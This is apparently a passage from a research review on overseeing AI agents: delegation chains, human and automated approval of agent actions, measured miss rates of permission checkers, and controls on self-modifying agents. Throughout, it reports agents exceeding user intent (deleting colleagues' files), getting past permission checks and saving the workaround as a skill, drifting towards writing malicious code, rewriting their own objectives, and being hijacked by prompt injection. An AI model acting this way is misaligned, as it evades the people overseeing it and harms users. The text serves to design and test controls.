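- **The site's contract** comes from the service that the agent wants to use, and it describes what the action will do there and whether anyone can reverse it.

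Each source can permit the action, send it for review or deny it, and the strictest verdict applies. In one example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its delegation permits this but the owner's rules require a review, so the campaign waits for a person to approve it.

An action must meet the conditions from all three sources, and an approval can't override a denial. If the delegation doesn't cover a $4,000 refund, the refund can't go through, even if a manager approves it in a review, until somebody changes the delegation. This is inconvenient when the refund is legitimate, but it stops an agent that has been refused once from looking for a more lenient approver.

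Kaul and colleagues describe a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet reported results from it. AgentBound protects only against actions that pass through it, and its decisions are only as good as the rules people write.

The three designs would treat a wrongful refusal differently. Suppose the refund agent is about to turn down a customer who deserves a full refund. The attestation hub would do nothing if the shop had registered only payments as actions that need evidence. AgentBound would intervene only if the owner's rules required a review of refusals. The Santander design would generate the full refund as an option regardless of the agent's preference, although the agent could still try to prevent its selection by giving it a low score. A shop that wants to guard against both unfair refusals and wrong payments would need to combine parts of more than one design.

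### Handing authority down

An approval counts only if the approver had the authority to give it, and with AI agents this can be hard to trace. A shop manager may give a task to one agent, which passes part of it to a second, which calls on a third. Ibrahim and Li (2026), who work at Huawei, propose in *Overlaying Governance* that every such chain must begin with a person who could have performed the action, and that authority should shrink as it moves down the chain, which engineers call attenuation. They also distinguish six types of delegation, and a shop could combine most of them.

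| Type | What it allows | How the shop might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the person may do | Probably never |
| Scoped | Only certain actions or resources | Refunds, but not price changes |
| Conditional | Action only in certain circumstances | Refunds only on domestic orders |
| Temporal | Action only for a set time | Refunds until 6 p.m. today |
| Depth-bounded | A set number of further handovers | One helper agent, which can't recruit another |
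| Group | Action only if several people agree to the delegation | Large refunds if two of three managers agree |

In one worked example, Bob lets an agent act for him for one hour. The agent can open a folder of design documents only while Bob is allowed to view it, the hour has not run out, and the agent has an active session in the engineering workspace that contains the folder. The software checks all three conditions at each request. Many existing systems instead issue a digital token whose contents stay the same until it expires, even if circumstances change.

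Ibrahim and Li give formal proofs that their rules don't weaken a company's existing permissions, but the proofs don't establish whether one task is narrower than another. A program can check that $200 is less than $500, but it has no general way to determine whether "resolve this complaint" is narrower than "keep this customer happy". The designers of each system therefore have to define what counts as narrower.

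Narrowing permissions at each step of delegation also doesn't limit the total. An agent with a limit of $500 per refund could create ten helpers with the same or a slightly lower limit, and together they could send out up to $5,000 at once. The shop would need one budget that they all share.

Group delegation is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because managers agree before they know what the agent will do. Two managers who let an agent handle large refunds for a week have approved a kind of action without looking at any particular refund.

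An agent that runs overnight may start while the person who authorised it is asleep. AgentBound handles this with a standing delegation, a long-term authorisation that doesn't permit any action by itself. Before each run, the software uses it to create a short-lived delegation tied to the latest version of the owner's rules. If the shop tightens its refund rules at 6 p.m., the agent that starts at midnight has to follow the new ones. The owner can cancel the standing delegation at any time.

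### When no answer comes

A fast agent that may act unless somebody objects will often finish before anybody can. Oktenli argues that such an action is in practice taken without authority, even if a commander is nominally supervising. The system should hold a high-stakes action for a limited time and abandon it if no approval arrives, just as it would after a refusal.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) applies the same principle to failures of the checking software. If an agent can't reach the program that decides on its requests, the agent must not act. Otherwise the control would disappear when something had gone wrong, and an attacker could remove it by taking that program offline.

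Their system also refuses any type of action that nobody has defined. It records the attempt so that a person can decide whether to define the action and set rules for it. It keeps one entry for each type of action, however many times the agent tries. Oswal and Cadeddu found this necessary because a refused agent tends to keep trying, and a separate entry for each attempt could fill the database.

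When a system refuses actions by default, each check takes time, and a fault in the checking software stops every agent that depends on it. Oswal and Cadeddu accept these drawbacks, but say simpler safeguards are enough when an agent has a small, fixed set of actions and its operator never has to convince an outsider of what the agent did. Their evidence comes from building the system and running it in a few private pilots, with no measured outcomes.

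A broken control can also appear to work. One of their own verification programs checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready, because the software treated the absence of errors as evidence that it was working. Refusing actions by default would not have helped, because nothing appeared to be missing. The remedy is to require each component to demonstrate regularly that it can do its job.

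AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test requests that show whether a team's human approvers respond. AWS recommends sending one every 90 days and classes an approver as inactive after two or more sessions without a response. These tests can reveal that an approver has left the company, but someone who approves every request without reading it would pass. To catch that person, a company would have to include some requests that ought to be refused.

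Waiting for approval is sometimes unsafe. NIST tells organisations to weigh the risk of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety may require an immediate response. An agent that detects a gas leak, for example, shouldn't have to wait for two signatures before it closes the valve. The plant's managers can approve that one protective action in advance and still require two people to agree before the agent reopens the valve.

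In the shop, inaction leaves a customer without their money. A refund request that times out should therefore go to another employee. If the shop recorded the request as refused, it would save money whenever its approvers were slow and have little reason to make them faster.

### Who appoints the approvers?

Anyone who can choose or impersonate the approvers can get around an approval requirement. On AWS, the administrators who manage a company's user accounts could reset an approver's login details and vote in their place. AWS (2026) therefore requires a six-digit code for each vote, which it sends to the approver's registered email address. The approver has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it. This protects the vote as long as the administrator can't also read the approver's email. AWS also requires the approval team to agree before requests from the approval system's administrator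 take effect, so that the administrator can't override the team alone.

The attestation hub has similar weak points. Whoever decides which keys the hub trusts could add the key of a fake testing service, and whoever writes the policy could lower the number of reviewers from two to none. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* leaves the organisation to set the policy and choose which actions need evidence. The Santander design moves selection power from the agent to whoever writes the program that generates the options. Changing any of these controls should need at least as much agreement as taking the actions they govern.

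Even if such changes require approval, someone has to choose the first team. In a company that is usually a senior manager, and the approvers may owe that manager their jobs. If the shop's head of finance picks two people from the finance department, both have a reason to keep refunds low. Like the shared false record, this shared interest pushes them towards the same mistakes. Rotating the duty within the department would make a private deal between two approvers harder, but it wouldn't remove the shared interest. The shop would get a more independent second opinion from someone whose manager and bonus have nothing to do with the cost of refunds.

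## How well do human approvals catch dangerous actions?

The arithmetic for two approvers assumed that each misses 30% of bad actions. When Anthropic tested people approving commands from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, they missed 86% of the dangerous ones. Claude Code used to ask its user before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test and explains why the company now lets a program answer most of these requests.

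### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission requests. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing harmful ran if a tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about their approvals.

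Testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the program that now does the approving, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Both therefore blocked 137 commands, and 110 got past both.

From these counts one can work out how different combinations of person and program would have done:

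| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| Program alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either can block | 943 (89.6%) |
| Program's block holds only if the person agrees | 137 (13.0%) |

Adding human review to the program raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. The testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the program blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of 6. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

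In the last arrangement, when the program blocks a command, the request goes to a person, who can still approve it. If the testers had answered those requests as they answered the others, they would have approved 800 of the 937 commands, and the program and testers together would have done slightly worse than people alone. Telling people that the program had blocked the command would presumably make them more careful, but the study didn't test this.

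Claude Code sometimes hands decisions back to people in this way. When auto mode blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval, so a person, the weaker reviewer, ends up checking some of the most troubled sessions. Anthropic makes an exception for commands that would send code or secrets outside the user's environment, which auto mode is designed never to approve. A user who wants to run one has to switch modes or run it personally.

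### Fatigue and misplaced trust

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after seeing many harmless ones. But testers who clicked quickly may also have got through the most requests, which could explain part of the decline.

Fatigue can't explain why testers who had seen few requests still missed about 83% of dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the command, and some may have assumed that the agent knew what it was doing. Psychologists call the second problem automation bias, a tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm. For example, an employee at the online shop might not look for a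 duplicate refund because the agent flagged none. It also leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. The employee might see the first refund on the screen and still pay the second because the agent recommends it.

Sending people fewer requests should reduce fatigue but may not reduce automation bias. A person who sees only five requests a day, all from an agent that has been right for months, has good reason to trust the next one.

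Neither reviewing code carefully nor knowing about the danger seems to make developers much more careful when approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did this, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Because volunteers were describing their own habits, the survey is better evidence that some careful code reviewers approve actions without close review than of exactly how many do.

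Approval requests sometimes leave out information a reviewer would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, which the reviewer cannot see from the command.

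Claude Code's usage data are consistent with this but don't prove it. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. This gap doesn't measure attention directly, because nearly all the requests may be harmless and people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach. But it suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can understand as a whole. Many users had also given up on reviewing requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

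For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A tool that learned from a tired user's approvals would permanently allow actions the user had approved without paying attention.

### Weighing a company's test of its own product

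Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. The test setting could also have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and someone whose own database is at stake may read more carefully, but people who know they are taking part in an evaluation may also be more careful than usual.

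The choice of commands is a more serious limitation. Auto mode is built to block clearly dangerous commands, and a score on those means little without a count of the harmless ones it also blocks, since a program that refused everything would have scored 100%. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, provides some of the missing data. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the program had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

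Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

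That comparison is weak evidence that the mode caused the difference. People choose their own mode, perhaps based on the task, and flagged sessions are not a random sample. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode's percentage would fall even if the two modes were equally safe.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment by an independent researcher, supports the general finding about people, though its figure is much less extreme. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of these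 unrequested actions.

They may have done better than Anthropic's testers because there were only 18 requests, each described the action in plain language, and seven were improper. Some of the seven were more obviously unwelcome than others. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, but about a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

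In another group, an AI model approved eight actions itself and sent ten to the participants, including all seven improper ones. Although these participants had fewer requests to review and should have refused most of them, they approved 46% of the improper actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Yan's groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance, but the result does not support the hope that people become vigilant once a program has filtered out the routine requests.

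Anthropic compares auto mode with the average user, and a careful expert could do much better. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An organisation following this advice would need to know whether its own reviewers are careful. If the shop's employees caught wrong refunds at the testers' rate, preventing each one would take about 74 hours of checking and cost $2,200 in wages.

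### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

Auto mode allows actions that only read information, and edits to files inside the user's project, without assessing them. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block them. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a command. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier commands, because they might contain an attacker's instructions.

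Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode as it stood in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 128 requests that were deliberately vague about which files, jobs or services the agent could touch. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that were out of bounds.

Part of the failure came from the exemption for project files. When the agent couldn't find the proper command, it often edited a file to get the same effect, and 36.8% of all actions skipped the classifier this way. But even among the 160 actions the classifier did assess, it missed 70.3% of the improper ones and blocked 31.9% of the proper ones.

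Newer software has not solved the problem. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, given the same 128 requests, the automated checkers in Claude Code 2.1.311, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code missed between 54% and 93% of out-of-bounds actions. In a typical case, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the checker approves deleting a colleague's files. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention that limit.

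Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 broke only rules that neither the user's request nor anything the agent had looked up contained. Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request saying whose files the agent could change, in which environment and for which part of the software. They put the same actions to the checkers again:

| Checker | Missed with the original request | Missed with the limits stated |
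|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |

The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 attempts. A more powerful checker model, by contrast, brought no real improvement. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict at the second stage, which the software treats as a block.

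An 89% catch rate and an 81% miss rate can both be accurate because the two studies tested different kinds of action. Anthropic's commands were visibly dangerous, whereas most of the actions in the vague tasks were wrong only because they broke an unwritten rule. In the shop, a $4,000 payment to an unknown account would be an example of the first kind. A refund on an order that, by office custom, only the wholesale team handles would be an example of the second.

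Neither test of vague requests included human approvers. A user who knows which files belong to a colleague might have caught many of these deletions if the approval request had named the owner. The user has information that the program lacks, but stating the limit once at the start is probably more reliable than trying to notice a violation in the middle of a long session.

The stated limits came from the benchmark's answer key and were complete, but real users will forget some. A checker can also have the rule but lack the facts needed to apply it. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in earlier results that Anthropic withholds from the checker. When several models were given the same test, checkers that had the rules but not these results missed 60% of improper job cancellations, compared with 4% when they had both. However,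 showing a checker more also gives an attacker more places to hide instructions, so designers have to balance that risk against the risk of missing improper actions.

### Where to put the checkpoints

An agent that asks before every step wears people out, and one that asks only at the end can waste an hour on an early mistake. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the choice as a problem of minimising time. A simplified version of the calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has 30 one-minute steps, each with a 5% chance of an error. A check takes one minute and catches any error, after which the agent redoes everything since the previous check. If a person checks after every *k* steps, the expected time in minutes is:

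(30 ÷ *k*) × (*k* + 1) ÷ 0.95^*k*

That comes to 63 minutes with a check after every step, 47 minutes with a check after every five steps, and 144 minutes with a single check at the end. In an experiment with 48 people, intermediate checks cut the time by 13.54% compared with checking at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

The calculation assumes that the person catches every error, but Anthropic's testers fell far short of that. Irreversible actions also need a check beforehand, even if it slows the job down, so minimising time is the wrong aim for them.

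Users' preferences about when agents should stop are broadly sensible. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to stop before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to stop when instructions were ambiguous.

People are less good at deciding such matters in advance. A third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed most of the decisions, and they then approved two-thirds of the improper actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked less than the people who had no rules. Yan added participants to this group late in recruitment, so not all of its members were assigned at random, but the result gives reason to doubt that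 letting users write the rules is enough. Yang and colleagues' limits worked because they specified whose files the agent could touch.

The evidence favours a program that checks every consequential action against written limits and can block it. People would agree the limits and the plan at the start, then decide the few irreversible or ambiguous cases that remain. Each approval request should state in plain words what the action will change and whether anyone can undo it. For the most damaging actions, a person in the middle of a task shouldn't be able to overrule the program with one click. The shop could instead require a manager to change the limit itself, or require several people to approve the action.

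Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode allowed 11% of dangerous commands. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on. Willison wants independent confirmation, and describes an attack that might still work, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a tool that secretly steals data. Willison would prefer to keep harmful tools and sensitive data out of the agent's reach, which doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

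### Can a program provide oversight?

Long before coding agents, governments were requiring officials to supervise algorithms that helped decide matters such as benefits and bail. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because agencies and vendors can point to the human in charge and avoid responsibility. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the proposal. Under a similar rule for AI agents, a company couldn't count an approval button as a control until it had measured what its approvers catch.

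Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, builds on this criticism but notes that researchers still dispute how strong the biases are. Laux thinks institutions can plan for unreliable supervisors, much as democracies plan for unreliable politicians. Supervisors would have to give reasons, serve for limited periods, decide collectively and answer to someone who can review their work.

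Laux also distinguishes people who can change a decision before it takes effect from those who correct it afterwards, for instance by checking logs. Anthropic's testers had to decide beforehand, while an agent waited for an answer, so their results are weak evidence of how well an auditor would do with a few hours and a full record.

The automated check catches obvious dangers far better than human approvers do, which is one argument for counting it as oversight, since approval is meant to prevent harm. Some aircraft makers set a precedent by letting the flight system override the pilot. But oversight also requires people to see what an agent is doing, and a classifier that silently allows an action doesn't show them. A gap in the check, such as the exemption for file edits, also exposes every user of the product at once, whereas a careless user endangers only one project.

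An automated check therefore needs human oversight of its own. Somebody has to choose its rules, sample what it allows as well as what it blocks, test it with dangerous requests and have the authority to switch the agent off. A legal duty of human oversight would be more credible if it required evidence of this work instead of a signature on each action. Few users can do this work yet. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said that they log or audit what their agents do.

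## What should be in place before an AI system changes itself or its objectives?

An automated check compares an agent's action with a rule. If the agent can rewrite the rule or the checking program, a long record of approved actions means much less. The online shop will face this problem when it lets its refund agent revise the refund rules, and possibly sooner, because an agent that keeps notes is already changing how it will handle future claims.

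### What can an agent change?

| What changes | Example at the shop | What makes it hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A note that customers who report a crushed box usually have photographs | People can read the note but can't easily tell how much it affects decisions |
| Instructions | A new line in the agent's prompt telling it to decide quickly | People can easily read and restore it, but it affects every case at once |
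| Tools and skills | A saved routine for tracing a lost parcel | Later tasks reuse it outside the circumstances that made it safe |
| Weights | Retraining the model on last year's decisions | Nobody can read the change, and it can affect unrelated tasks |
| Evaluator | The test that decides which new routines to keep | A fault in it lets through bad changes of every other kind |
| Objective | "Pay valid claims" becomes "pay out less" | Later decisions look correct by the new standard |

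The evaluator, the part of the system that scores proposed changes, can do harm even if nobody alters it. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of two proposed updates, one with a harmful-action rate of 10% and the other of 30%. Picking between them at random would give an average rate of 20%. An evaluator that counts only finished tasks might always pick the second, making the rate ten percentage points higher than under random choice.

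Gong and colleagues also treat the updater, the procedure that produces changes, as open to change. One unsafe routine affects the tasks that use it, but if the agent removes the security check from the procedure for admitting routines, every later routine can be unsafe. AI companies set their own thresholds for AI that does this kind of work on its successors.

Ordinary learning can weaken an AI system's safety even without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports tests of an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct model. The agent learned from ordinary programming problems, either by accumulating memories or by revising its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows. The researchers then tested how it responded to requests for malicious code.

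| What the agent changed | Requests refused, before and after | Attacks that succeeded, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 46.3% → 11.9% | 53.1% → 75.0% |
| Workflow | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

*Your Agent May Misevolve* treats the workflow changes as more damaging, although refusals fell by slightly more percentage points after the memory changes. The results cover one model and one set of harmful requests. Still, nobody had told the agent to become more compliant, and a test of its programming skill would not have revealed the change.

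### Why restoring old instructions may not restore old behaviour

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides an agent into five layers: its original training, its later safety training, its written description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights during use. Tallam scores how hard each layer is to govern:

difficulty = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (observability + 0.05)

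With Tallam's illustrative values, the self-description scores 0.02, even though it changes most often, because people can easily read and restore it. Memory scores 0.61 and weights 0.90. These values are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that an organisation that reviews every edit to its agent's instructions and ignores the agent's memory is monitoring the wrong layer.

The layers also affect one another. An agent instructed to decide quickly will pick out different details of a claim and save different notes. If the shop restores the old instructions a month later, the notes from that month remain. Tallam calls this a ratchet, because the longer people wait to reverse a change, the less the reversal achieves.

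Tallam tested this on an agent that used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Tallam first replaced the agent's self-description, changing its instructions from being careful and open about uncertainty to being concise and decisive. The agent then dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and could save memories of those exchanges. Finally, Tallam restored the original self-description but kept the memories.

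At each stage, the agent answered five difficult questions, such as whether to install a security patch without full data. A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the new, decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the edited description and 5.4 after Tallam restored the original. The share of the change that survived was therefore:

(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Five questions and one model are weak evidence, and a follow-up makes the result harder to interpret. Tallam ran ten tasks on small models from OpenAI and Anthropic and compared the meaning of the answers without using a second model as judge. On average, nearly 80% of the shift remained after the original description was restored. But the memories were 50 general technical questions and answers unrelated to the edit, so some of the effect may come from giving a model any extra text. Tallam acknowledges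 that the follow-up can't separate this effect from that of lessons the agent carried over.

Either explanation gives the shop a reason to restore the instructions and the notes together. If the agent's only lasting changes are in text, restoring all of that text gives the model the same input as before. The shop would lose anything useful the agent had learned since, so it should label each note with the version of the instructions in force when the agent wrote it. It could then delete only the suspect notes. Changes to weights can't be separated this way, so the usual remedy is to restore a saved copy of the whole model.

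### When does an agent have reason to change its objective?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied this question mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Their agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events, and it chooses actions to maximise the expected total. At each step, it can also choose the utility function it will use from then on.

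In their example, a designer rewards an agent for winning at chess. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

- **A hedonistic agent** judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time. It makes the change, because it will then score every outcome as perfect.
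- **An ignorant agent** judges the future by its present function but doesn't foresee that the change will alter its behaviour. It sees no cost in the change, so it may make it.
- **A realistic agent** judges the future by its present function and does foresee the effect. It predicts that it would stop trying to win, and it leaves the function alone.

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent able to modify itself will keep pursuing its original objective if and only if it anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current objective. If the designer chose a bad objective, the same reasoning gives the agent a motive to keep it.

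The proof also assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped this assumption and found that small mistakes can grow exponentially. Suppose the agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to ε, and that it values each step's reward at γ times the reward of the step before. If the agent can earn at most 1 per step, the most it can lose from step *t* onwards is:

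min(ε ÷ γ^(*t*−1), 1 ÷ (1 − γ))

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and an error tolerance of ε = 0.01, the agent can earn a total reward of at most 10. The possible loss starts at 0.01 and reaches the full 10 by step 67, because a loss of 10 that begins 66 steps from now counts as less than 0.01 to the agent today. The agent could therefore make a change now that eventually loses all the reward it could have earned.

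Other flaws are less dangerous in this model. An agent that chooses perfectly but is wrong by 0.01 about what people value can lose at most 0.2. The loss doesn't grow over time because the agent has no reason to move away from an objective it regards as correct.

Tětek and colleagues calculated the worst case, assuming that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody can correct it. An operator can remove both conditions by limiting what the agent may change and keeping the power to reverse those changes, so the result is more a reason to have controls than a prediction of disaster.

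Most agents built on language models don't have an explicit utility function to overwrite, so these theorems apply to them only loosely. Their objectives are more likely to shift through notes, instructions and scores. Gong and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly earns rewards for trusting a familiar collaborator and gradually comes to treat familiarity as permission. Nobody edited the agent's stated objective, so a control that protected only that objective would miss the change.

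### A workaround that becomes a skill

Gong and colleagues use the example of a coding agent that gets past a permission check to finish a repair. If the agent saves nothing, the failure ends with that task, but if it saves the workaround as a reusable skill, it can use the skill in later tasks without any record of how the skill was acquired. The skill may also earn high scores, because the repairs succeed. A model trained on those repairs could learn the same shortcut, and deleting the skill would not remove the shortcut from the model.

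They recommend four controls, each of which would deal with a different part of this problem.

The first safeguard is a limit on what the agent may change. It may propose new skills, but it can't edit the security tests or give itself more permissions. This limit alone would not stop the agent from saving the workaround as a skill, because it is allowed to save skills. Gong and colleagues would therefore also restrict which information can shape a lasting change, for instance by checking its source.

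The next control is to test a change before keeping it. The agent's proposed skill stays in an isolated copy of the system while people or programs examine it. The test has to look for permission violations, because the skill would pass a test of whether the repair worked. It should also cover how changes work in combination. At the shop, one routine might refund trusted customers without further checks, and a separate note might define anyone with five past orders as trusted. Each could pass its own test, but together they would let a fraudster collect unchecked refunds after five cheap purchases.

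An agent that proposes a change should not be the one to approve it. Having a second AI model review the change doesn't guarantee independence, because that model may share the first one's blind spots. Gong and colleagues want stronger separation for changes to the evaluator or the updater, with approval required from an authority that the change itself can't replace.

Finally, every accepted change needs a traceable version. The operator records where the change came from, the evidence for it, who verified it, which permissions it altered and what later depended on it. If somebody discovers the workaround six months later, the operator can find the workflows and models that used it, isolate them and test them again. Testing has to continue after the repair because the agent may learn the same workaround again.

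These controls are recommendations from a survey, and Gong and colleagues say existing methods provide only partial evidence and control. Even with complete records, restoring an earlier version doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The shop can restore an old refund rule in seconds, but it still has to find the customers the agent refused under the new one.

### Writing the tests before the capability

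Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, built many of these controls into an open software system called Antahkarana. A release gate is a set of tests that developers write before they write a new capability, and that the capability must pass before release. Each test checks a claim that a measurement could disprove, such as that no malicious instruction hidden in a document leads to a real action. A program determines whether the system passes. The software reruns all earlier tests on every change, and their number grew from 122 to 563 as the system gained features.

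Writing the tests first is especially useful when a system improves itself, because the system then has to meet a standard it didn't choose. If the shop's agent could write a new refund rule and then decide what counts as success, it could choose a measure the rule already satisfies.

Soni's system may make its own policy stricter without asking anyone, but a person must approve any change that loosens it. The process works as follows:

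1. The system proposes a change to a policy rule, such as a threshold or a list of blocked actions. The format for proposals has no way to express a change to the tests or to the program that judges proposals.
2. A fixed program works out whether the change tightens or loosens the policy. It ignores what the proposer calls it.
3. The program tests the proposed policy against known attacks and past cases. It rejects the proposal if the predicted effect doesn't match the measured one.
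4. If a tightening change passes, the software can apply it automatically. A loosening change waits for a person.

In a demonstration, the system examined some near misses and proposed lowering its notification threshold from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. An action that scored 0.70 would previously have gone ahead without a notification but would now trigger one. The proposal passed the tests, so the software adopted it without human approval. Raising the threshold back to 0.80 would have required human approval.

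The tighten-only rule doesn't cover changes that make a system more capable, since a better way of solving problems is neither stricter nor looser. Soni uses a separate gate with five conditions for these changes. The change must produce a verified improvement and pass attack tests, and the operator must be able to reverse it in one step. Some of the tests must be new, so that the system can't simply learn the answers. The system can't edit the gate, and its stated confidence doesn't count as evidence.

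Soni tried this gate with a small language model. The gate accepted a new strategy that the system proposed for itself, and accuracy on test questions the system had not practised on rose from 20% to 70%. In the same run, the gate rejected a planted candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

This is encouraging evidence that a gate can admit a useful change while blocking some bad ones. But the figures come from a single run, and the gate already had a rule against the way the planted candidate cheated. A harder test would be a subtler change, such as one that improves accuracy but also makes the model more likely to comply with requests for malicious code. The gate would catch that change only if the attack tests included such requests.

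### What checking 291 states does and does not prove

Soni also checked that the system can't act without permission. In Antahkarana, a program called the control ring assesses each proposed action. If it allows the action, it issues a single-use token for that action alone, and the tools that carry out actions won't run without that token.

To test this, Soni wrote a simplified model of the process, covering the ring's verdicts, the tokens, the actions and a supervisor's power to pause the system. At the chosen size, the model can reach 291 states. A program checked them all and found none in which an action happened without a valid token, a token worked twice, or the system acted after a supervisor had stopped it.

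This is stronger than ordinary testing, which tries only some of the possibilities. Within the model, no sequence of events, however unlikely, gets around the ring. Soni also made three deliberately faulty versions of the model to test the checker, which found the faults in sequences of 4, 5 and 8 steps. This test guards against the problem Oswal and Cadeddu had with their own verification program, which for fifty days reported that it was ready while checking nothing.

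The proof covers only a small model, so it could miss faults that appear only with more agents or a longer chain of events. The real software may also differ from the model. Soni replays records of the software's behaviour through the model to catch differences. One million artificially generated records passed, which makes undetected differences less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The proof does not cover the part that assigns risk scores, because the system learns that part from data. If the scoring part gives a fraudulent $4,000 refund a low score, the ring allows the payment and issues a valid token, and the payment system accepts the token. Every property Soni proved still holds. A similar proof at the shop would show that no refund goes out without permission, but not that the customer deserved the refund.

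Soni acknowledges these limits, and adds that all the results come from the system's own tests. Soni plans to invite outsiders to attack it.

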